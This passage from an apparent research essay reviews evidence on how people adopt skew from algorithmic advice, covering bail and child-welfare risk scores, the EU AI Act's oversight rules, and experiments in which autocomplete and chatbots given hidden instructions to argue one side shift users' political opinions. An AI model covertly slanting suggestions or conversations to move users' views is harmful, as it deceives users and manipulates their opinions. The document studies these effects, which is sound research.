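Individual corrections also varied widely around the average. Changes to one Turkish applicant's score ranged from a reduction of 80 points to an increase of 20. Some participants therefore made the outcome worse for that applicant, and the group's average depended on others improving it.

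After the scoring, participants saw a shortlist of two applicants for each job. The skewed algorithm never shortlisted a Turkish applicant. Participants were dissatisfied with 60% of the skewed algorithm's shortlists and 50% of the fair algorithm's. Across both groups, the most common complaint was that the algorithm should have given more weight to previous experience. Far fewer people asked for applicants from more varied backgrounds, so monitoring only complaints about fairness would have missed most of the dissatisfaction.

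Attitudes towards Turkish people explained little of how participants responded. The researchers compared three measures of attitude with the total size of participants' changes for each of the two jobs, and only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, at a small −0.16. The total included changes in either direction, so someone who lowered a Turkish applicant's score could appear as independent of the algorithm as someone who raised it.

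People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to report a bias in favour of Germans, as selective adherence would predict. But the correlation was only 0.18, and negative feelings explained about 5% of the variation in who reported a bias. The analysis also included all 260 participants, half of whom had seen fair scores and so had no such bias to report.

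## What officials do with skewed scores in practice

Participants in most laboratory experiments have little information that the machine lacks, and nobody suffers if they get an answer wrong. A judge setting bail has a police officer's account of the arrest and may hear from a defence lawyer. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge may face public anger and lose an election. Judges can override a score, and so can the hotline workers who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate.

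These differences could reduce or increase the transfer of a skew. Extra information helps an official recognise a wrong score, but an official who fears blame can find it safer to follow the score anyway. In the courts that researchers have studied, recommendations have influenced decisions much less than in the résumé experiment. But judges departed from the recommendations more for some groups than for others, which can create a skew that the tool didn't have.

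### A randomised trial of a bail score

The strongest court evidence comes from Imai, Jiang and colleagues' trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The PSA gives each arrested person two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Rules turn these into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

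For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, a court official calculated the PSA for every case but put it in the judge's file only when the case number was even, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). Whether the judge saw the score was therefore a matter of chance. Judges also had information that the PSA didn't use. They had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case, and a defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

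Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on AI in judicial decisions, including this trial. They report that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time. This figure overstates the PSA's influence because it includes decisions the judges would have made without it. Judges with the PSA did not differ significantly from judges without it in how often they were too harsh or too lenient, as measured by who went on to reoffend. The same was true for each gender and race.

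The PSA itself seems to have been skewed towards harshness. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared its recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone. The PSA was wrong more often, and it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended than the judges did. Yet judges who saw its recommendations did not impose unnecessary cash bail significantly more often, so they can't have adopted much of the skew.

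Officials may still have adopted some of the skew. The trial had 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in about 30% of them, so a comparison of two halves of the sample has a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points. The margin is wider for a single racial group, so not detecting a racial difference is weak evidence that there was none.

### How far recommendations move bail decisions

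The transfer rate can be roughly estimated in two other places. In June 2011 a Kentucky law began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, who made up 90% of cases. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that 63% of these defendants went free before trial before the law and 67% after it. If judges had always followed the recommendation, that share would have risen by 37 points, to 100%. It rose by 4 points, which gives a transfer rate of about 0.11.

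Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the bail decision itself rather than whether the defendant went free. After allowing for trends among high-risk defendants, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received no money bail rose by 15 points from 31%, a rate of 0.22. Part of the difference between the two Kentucky figures may arise because some defendants can pay money bail, so removing it doesn't change whether they go free.

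*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where the tool recommends detention for anyone with the highest score for new crime. The share of defendants released falls by almost 14 percentage points where the recommendation switches from release to detention.

| Decision | Change if judges always followed | Actual change | Transfer rate |
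|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, release before trial | 37 points | 4 points | 0.11 |
| Kentucky, no money bail | 69 points | 15 points | 0.22 |
| Mid-Atlantic city, release at the cut-off | 100 points | 14 points | 0.14 |

These rates measure the effect of all recommendations, right or wrong, so they apply to a skew only if judges treat skewed recommendations like any others. The last figure also compares two different recommendations rather than a recommendation with none, and the risk score on the judge's report changes at the same point. Still, all three rates are close to the rate of about 0.1 among the Italian and German professionals who chose between unequal applicants, and far below the 0.7 to 1 in the résumé experiment.

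In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. Their evidence is thin. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Another review they cite, of 21 articles, found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but also that few of the studies were good. Their paper is not an exhaustive review, and nearly all of its evidence comes from the United States.

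The evidence also comes from an old kind of tool. Most risk tools in use are simple point systems. The PSA, for example, adds up points for nine factors such as age and past convictions. A score of 4 out of 6 comes with no argument for a judge to consider. A chatbot that explains its recommendation in fluent prose might influence judges more, but these studies can't show whether it would.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

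Albright mainly asked why Kentucky's judges changed their decisions at all. Court staff could already tell them a defendant's risk level before June 2011, and the law did not change how staff calculated it. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys information about risk, the new recommendation should have had no effect.

Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. In her model, a judge who sets money bail bears a cost if the defendant stays in jail, and a judge who sets none bears a cost if the defendant commits a crime or misses court. The judge sets money bail when

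chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose half of those who get money bail stay in jail, and the judge counts detaining someone as a loss of 1 and a release that goes wrong as a loss of 5. The judge will then set money bail for anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If an official recommendation to release halves the blame for a release that goes wrong, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance now avoids money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

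The clearest support comes from people arrested for minor offences who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges could easily see without the tool that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share who received no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The law's one other relevant change was to require judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, but Albright estimates that they already did so in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, she estimates that the recommendation alone raised the share of defendants just below the high-risk cut-off who avoided money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from the roughly 16% who would otherwise have done so.

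If she is right, a judge can follow a tool's skewed recommendations without believing them. A tool that recommends detention too often for one group makes releasing members of that group riskier for the judge's career, whatever the judge thinks of the individual defendant. Experiments in which participants are not held accountable for the outcome would not detect this effect.

Elections seem to affect how closely judges follow algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the public benefited little from the increased compliance.

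### Adopting a skew and adding one's own

When outcomes differ between two groups after an agency introduces a score, the score may be responsible, but officials can also produce the difference by following a fair score more often for one group than for the other. One possible cause is selective adherence, which the laboratory experiments tested.

Suppose that without a tool, judges release 30% of each of two groups of low-risk defendants, A and B. With the tool, the share of each group they release moves from 30% toward the share the tool recommends releasing. The size of that move is the transfer rate times the gap between the two shares.

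| Score and response | Tool recommends releasing (A, B) | Transfer rate (A, B) | Judges release (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral score, even response | 100%, 100% | 0.20, 0.20 | 44%, 44% | 0 |
| Neutral score, uneven response | 100%, 100% | 0.30, 0.10 | 51%, 37% | 14 |
| Skewed score, even response | 100%, 80% | 0.20, 0.20 | 44%, 40% | 4 |
| Skewed score, uneven response | 100%, 80% | 0.30, 0.10 | 51%, 35% | 16 |
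| Skewed score, corrected | 100%, 80% | 0.20, 0.28 | 44%, 44% | 0 |

The neutral score in the second row produces a larger gap than the skewed score in the third. An auditor who examined only the recommendations would approve the neutral tool and reject the skewed one. The last row shows that officials can also correct a skewed score by responding to it unevenly, if they know which group the tool treats too harshly.

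Officials may have a gap of their own before the tool arrives. If t is the average transfer rate for the two groups, the final gap has three parts:

final gap = (1 − t) × officials' own gap + t × gap in the recommendations + effect of uneven responses

Kentucky comes close to isolating the last part. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, Black and white people had received similar decisions before the law, and afterwards all of them received the same recommendation, so the first two parts were about zero. The 2024 version of Albright's paper estimates that the recommendation raised the share without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The transfer rates are roughly 0.25 and 0.13. Her direct estimate of the difference was 8.0 points and statistically significant. The 2025 version leaves this comparison out of its main text, so I would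 put less weight on it than on the overall effect.

After the law took effect, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. This figure includes high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation against money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. Judges' departures from the recommendation made the gap almost three times as large.

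Most of this racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everyone, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright's analysis let the response to the law vary by judge, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Suppose one judge raises release rates by 20 percentage points for every race and another raises them by 5. If 90% of group A appears before the first judge and 90% of group B before the second, release rates rise by 18.5 points for A and 6.5 for B, even though each judge treats both groups the same.

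In Virginia's sentencing system, both the risk score and the judges' own decisions show disparities. The state introduced the score in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. They found no detectable drop in incarceration or gain in public safety. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

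A Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summary of the work (2021) mentions racial disparities in the score itself, and judges' departures from the score went in the same direction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment predicted sentences more lenient than the tool recommended, while being Black predicted longer ones. This is consistent with racial bias but doesn't prove it, because judges may have responded to facts missing from the data.

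Judges may have overridden some scores for reasons other than correcting errors. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Young people reoffend more often, but a judge may consider them less to blame and override the score for that reason.

Even a badly skewed tool might add less to a racial gap than uneven overrides do. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that a machine-learning model for New York City would recommend release 8 points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or reoffend. With a transfer rate of 0.14 for both groups, that would create a gap of about 1 point in judges' decisions. Kentucky's judges produced an 8-point gap from identical recommendations. This comparison is rough because the places and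 outcomes differ.

### Which judges gain from overriding

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' overrides remove a tool's errors, using 37,855 cases from 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the tool only because she prefers to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done, but the court assigned judges almost at random, and some released nearly everyone. The researchers could therefore use the trend from strict judges to lenient ones to estimate what share of a group would have missed court or been arrested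 again if judges had released everyone in it.

The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate among the people judges released was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone.

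The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to recent events. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 points. The more accurate judges' release rate did not fall in this way.

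Using their discretion, only about a third of the judges produced a smaller gap than the tool did between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The more accurate judges tended to be in this group, so there was no trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where judges working alone made fewer errors than the PSA. One possible reason is that the judges had different information. Dane County's judges decided at a hearing, sometimes after a defence lawyer had spoken. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The tools and the measures of error also differed. A further trial of the PSA, in Utah, may help explain the conflict. Judges there decide from paper files alone, so, as *Triage Score* (2026) explains, the researchers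 could see everything the judges saw.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. The workers had changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

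This result is better than those of most experiments with clinicians, perhaps because of the type of error. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) notes that the fault affected information about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services, and that workers could see the correct information in their own records. A worker who reads that a family has a long history and sees a low score has a reason to doubt the score. If the tool had the right information but gave too much weight to something like poverty, the records would contain nothing to contradict it. The study therefore shows that officials can catch wrong inputs, but skewed scores often come from the weight a tool gives to correct ones.

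Workers also seem to have reduced a racial disparity in the Allegheny tool's decisions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the tool's decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. In that research, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county would investigate was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for workers using it.

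The tool's gap was 20 points and the workers' was 9, but how much of the tool's skew the workers adopted depends on the gap they would have produced without it. If that gap was 9 points, they adopted none of the tool's disparity. If it was 5, the transfer rate was (9 − 5) ÷ (20 − 5), or 0.27.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere in child protection, compared workers with and without a tool and found that access to it reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Without the tool, workers' decisions already had a racial gap. Giving Black and white children the same low score pulled decisions about both towards the same point, an effect represented by the (1 − t) term in the formula above. Kentucky had no such gap among low- and moderate-risk defendants, so an even response to the scores would have left disparities unchanged, and an uneven one could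 only create a gap.

### What European law expects of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, policing, courts and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when a system makes recommendations for people to act on. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

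The Act originally applied these duties to such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing. The date currently in force is in the Act's latest consolidated text.

Article 14 addresses over-reliance more directly than uneven overrides. Its general aim is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, but its list of what reviewers must be able to do doesn't mention the risk of following a system more readily for one group than for another. A court like those in Kentucky could give its judges full authority to override and still have a racial gap that the recommendations did not contain. To find that gap, the court would have to record each recommendation with the judge's decision and compare how often judges followed the same recommendation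 for different groups.

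## How skewed writing help and chatbots move opinions

A judge who sees a risk score knows that it is a recommendation and can follow or override it. Autocomplete makes no explicit recommendation, but shows text after the cursor that the writer can keep by pressing a key or replace by typing something else. If the suggestions always favour one side of a debate, the writer may argue for that side under their own name. Similarly, a chatbot that explains a housing law may leave out the arguments against it without ever telling the user what to think.

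Many of these questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, also have no verifiably correct answer, so skew here means a consistent lean towards one side rather than a demonstrable error. Users can't discover that lean by comparing the advice with what later happens.

### Autocomplete that argues for one side

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Another 500 people then judged which side each sentence supported.

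Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation. Haste explains part of this shift, which was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

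Participants' attitudes shifted less than their writing did. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Each assistant shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Three years later, several of the same researchers tested more contested issues in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*). Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another had suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third group read a list of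 the AI's arguments before writing without the assistant. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect than using the assistant.

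In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view", which the assistant completed by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinion weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's view changed. People who had the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change.

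Few participants noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. According to Science News, about three quarters called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two judgements, so some people may have found the suggestions reasonable even though they noticed the slant. In the earlier experiment, which used the same wording, 10% of people who shared the assistant's opinion said its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

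### Information, self-persuasion or social norms

One possible explanation is that the suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind and leave out the other's. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about connections across the world. For each extra percentage point of suggestions on a topic, the topic's share of the finished text was 0.64 points higher, and the share that people had written on it themselves was 0.24 points higher.

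These two figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. Autocomplete continues what a person has already written, so a writer who is already interested in a topic gets more suggestions about it. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the difference in topics between the two groups is good evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions. When a suggestion appeared, many had stopped working out their own ideas and started judging whether they agreed with it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so it still determined their topic. Writers felt in control because they could always delete the text, though they could not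 choose which ideas the assistant offered.

A second explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe what they have written. Williams-Ceci told Dolan this could happen in several ways. People might adjust their stated opinion to match their essay, or infer their opinion from it, especially if they had no firm view before. Writing for one side might also make its arguments easier to remember, which is similar to the first explanation.

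Social norms could matter too. A writer might want to agree with the assistant, as people often do with a partner, or might assume its fluent text reflects what informed people think. Jakesch and colleagues found that 84% of participants who shared the assistant's opinion considered it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it considered it not knowledgeable. But the researchers had presented the assistant as a tool, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it. None of these autocomplete experiments varied whose views the suggestions seemed to represent, so the evidence on norms is indirect.

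The list of arguments is the best test of whether selective information explains the shift in opinions. If information alone caused the shift, reading the arguments should have changed opinions about as much as using the assistant did. In their preprint, Williams-Ceci and colleagues concluded that the assistant works partly by leading people to put skewed views into their own writing. The published abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, makes the weaker claim that easier access to the information does not fully explain the effect.

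The weaker claim seems right to me, because the list and the assistant differed in more than who wrote the words. Autocomplete shows its arguments repeatedly, fits them to the sentence in progress and interrupts people while they are still deciding what to say, whereas a list is easy to skim once and forget.

The people who accepted no suggestions still shifted towards the AI's position, which is hard to explain if writers have to adopt the assistant's words for their opinions to change. They could still have made the same arguments in their own words. Because they chose not to accept suggestions, they may also have differed from the control group from the start. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true in 2026, those who accepted none should have started further from the AI's position, which makes their shift harder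 to dismiss. An experiment that randomly prevented some people from accepting suggestions would better separate the effect of reading suggestions from the effect of writing with them.

### Chatbots with a political slant

Conversations with a skewed chatbot also move opinions, even though users don't have to write the skewed words themselves. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants acted as a city mayor, divided spare funds among four areas, discussed the split with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows how their allocations changed when the chatbot leaned towards the other party.

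| Area | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

All these changes are toward the chatbot's slant, although the last could be due to chance. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version put more emphasis on security and the liberal version on fairness. This fits the selective-information explanation.

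In the other task, participants asked chatbots about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Chatbots that opposed a topic lowered support for it in both parties, including the party that usually favoured it. Chatbots that supported a topic usually had no detectable effect beyond that of the neutral version. On topics that liberals usually support, this was partly because the neutral version itself made both parties more favourable. An experiment that uses a "neutral" model as its baseline can therefore miss a skew which that model shares with the one being tested.

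Fisher and colleagues report that people who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected, but the evidence is weak. The clearest result came from Democrats on conservative topics, and only 49 Democrats claimed such knowledge. The paper also describes knowledge as a control variable, which shows whether knowledgeable people's opinions changed differently overall, not whether the slanted chatbots influenced them less.

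Recognising the slant did not detectably reduce its influence either. About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and their opinions seemed to move as much as those of the rest of the group. But people weren't randomly assigned to notice the slant, and a more extreme conversation could both expose it and be more persuasive, which would hide a benefit of noticing. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

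In a later and broader study, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved towards its measured position by 3.5 percentage points on average. The shift did not depend on how familiar they were with such models, how much news they followed or how interested they were in politics. They moved less when the model argued against their own party. This is a form of selective adherence, which the hiring experiments mostly did not find, though people may simply have more counterarguments ready when they disagree.

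The average of 3.5 points came entirely from models instructed to argue for one side, which moved people over 10 points further than uninstructed models. Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from the uninstructed models and could rule out any effect large enough for them to consider meaningful. Yet these models do lean politically. When the researchers put real users' political questions to five recent models, a panel of other models rated more answers liberal than conservative for all five, by 7 to 24 percentage points. But the panel rated most answers neutral, so a single conversation may contain too little slant to change anyone's mind.

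A small experiment suggests that chatbots change more people's opinions when they disagree with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave both sides. Opinions changed among 59% of people who talked to the opposing chatbot, 33% with the reinforcing one and 31% with the balanced one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. People whose view a chatbot reinforces also have less reason to change it.

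### Why a warning might work in a chat but not in autocomplete

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the autocomplete once they knew it was skewed. In their second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure significantly reduced the shift in opinion. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. But the experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it might have missed a small reduction.

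Warnings did work in political conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. A chatbot tried to change participants' views on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions, usually by arguing against their initial position. Some participants first read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

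The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. Overall trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

The results may differ because the warnings had different content. Science News compares the autocomplete warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which doesn't mention anyone's motives. The setting may matter more. A person who expects a chatbot to argue can look for weak points in each message. But an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence, and the writer has to read it before deciding whether to be suspicious. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might have to appear alongside the suggestions. No experiment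 has tested the same warning in both settings, or shown whether it works better where users can check the answer.

Suspecting a chatbot of bias can also make people less receptive to its corrections. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it 28% less effective at correcting people's beliefs.

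### Eight weeks with a skewed chatbot

In all these experiments, the researchers asked people to discuss the issue on which the system was skewed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they gave some participants' chatbots hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

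After eight weeks, the hidden instructions had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month, the hidden instructions changed support by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open argument changed it by 21 points.

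The hidden skew had few chances to influence people. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage conversations about basic income, but the chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the chatbot never saw a mention.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received at least one such argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings received over twice as many arguments as the third whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions did not shift detectably more. The arguments were also short. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in the conversations with hidden persuasion, compared with 212 in the open one.

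A provider whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would risk discovery. Even with these brief mentions, users rated the skewed chatbot slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet their opinions moved ten times as far as those of people who saw only the brief mentions, so recognising persuasion is evidently not enough to prevent it.

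These results suggest that the autocomplete experiments also overstate the effect on an average user, because every participant wrote about the relevant issue. The experiments may better estimate the effect on people who often write about politics, such as campaign staff or students with an essay to finish. Attitude changes can last for at least a few weeks. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, the effect was 0.17 standard deviations immediately afterward and 0.10 three weeks later.

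### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Software could show writers an assistant's influence if they don't notice it themselves. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured influence by how closely people's writing resembled the AI's text. Their 47 participants read a short story and completed an analytical task and a creative task, one with AI help and one without. The researchers compared every response with the AI's text for that task, including responses by people who had never seen it, so any extra similarity among those who had seen it would be a sign of influence.

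The experiment used four measures of similarity between texts. The first divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. It rose from 0.093 without AI help to 0.108 with it. Similarity in grammatical structure and in positive or negative tone also rose, while the rise in similarity of meaning could have been due to chance. Most of the increase came from the analytical task, in which the AI gave a full answer, rather than the creative one, in which it gave only bullet points. This may be because bullet points leave writers more freedom, but the tasks also differed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

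Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with a sidebar that shows these similarities as the user types. Users paste in the AI text they have consulted, and bars rise or fall as the draft becomes more or less like it. Four students used it while thinking aloud. One tried to lower the bars, but another concluded from them that he or she "could rely more" on the AI. The test was too small to show whether the editor reduces borrowing, and it did not measure attitudes or use skewed suggestions.

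Textual similarity is also a poor measure of whether someone has adopted an opinion. Suppose an assistant suggests "The death penalty should be illegal." If a writer changes the last word to "legal", the two sentences share five of their seven distinct words, a similarity score of 0.71, but take opposite positions. A writer who puts "Executions ought to be banned" agrees with the assistant but scores 0.10. Paraphrasing could therefore lower the similarity scores without reducing the skew in the opinions expressed.

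### Why attitudes rarely have a transfer rate

Calculating a transfer rate requires measuring the advice and the decision on the same scale. This is roughly possible for the posts in the 2023 experiment, because the same judges rated the participants' and the assistants' sentences. Of the full sentences the assistants suggested, 86% supported the intended side. If the rest were neutral, the two assistants' suggestions averaged 0.86 and −0.86, a difference of 1.72. The two groups' posts differed by about 0.58, so the rate is 0.58 ÷ 1.72, or 0.34. As in the pension experiment, the comparison is between two advisors. Suggestions that completed a participant's half-written sentence were less one-sided, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

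An attitude survey can measure how far people moved, but calculating the transfer rate also requires knowing how far the advice was from the control group's average. Participants mark a number from 1 to 5, but a suggestion about the Eighth Amendment has no number on that scale. Suppose the control group averaged 3 and the assistant moved people by half a point. The transfer rate would be 0.5 if the assistant's arguments represented a position of 4, but 0.25 if they represented a 5. Expressing the shift in standard deviations doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how widely opinions vary, not on how far away the advice was.

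Researchers could ask other people to rate the position that the suggestions express. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) similarly defines distortion in finished texts by how readers perceive the writer's opinions. Having the model complete the survey would be easier but less reliable, because a model's own choice can differ from the advice it gives. This happened in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues.

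Without such ratings, the data still give a lower limit on the transfer rate for attitudes. The limit assumes that the favourable assistant in the 2023 experiment would always have answered that social media is good for society, the most extreme position possible. The assistant raised the share of people who gave that answer from 35% to 45%, so the transfer rate was at least (45 − 35) ÷ (100 − 35), or about 0.15.

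## How exposure to a skewed advisor changes later judgements

A conversation with a skewed chatbot can change people's opinions for weeks, and practical judgements may change in a similar way. A radiologist who has used software that over-diagnoses a disease may begin to over-diagnose it herself, even on scans the software has not assessed. Carryover is skew in a person's own judgements when they can see no advice on the case.

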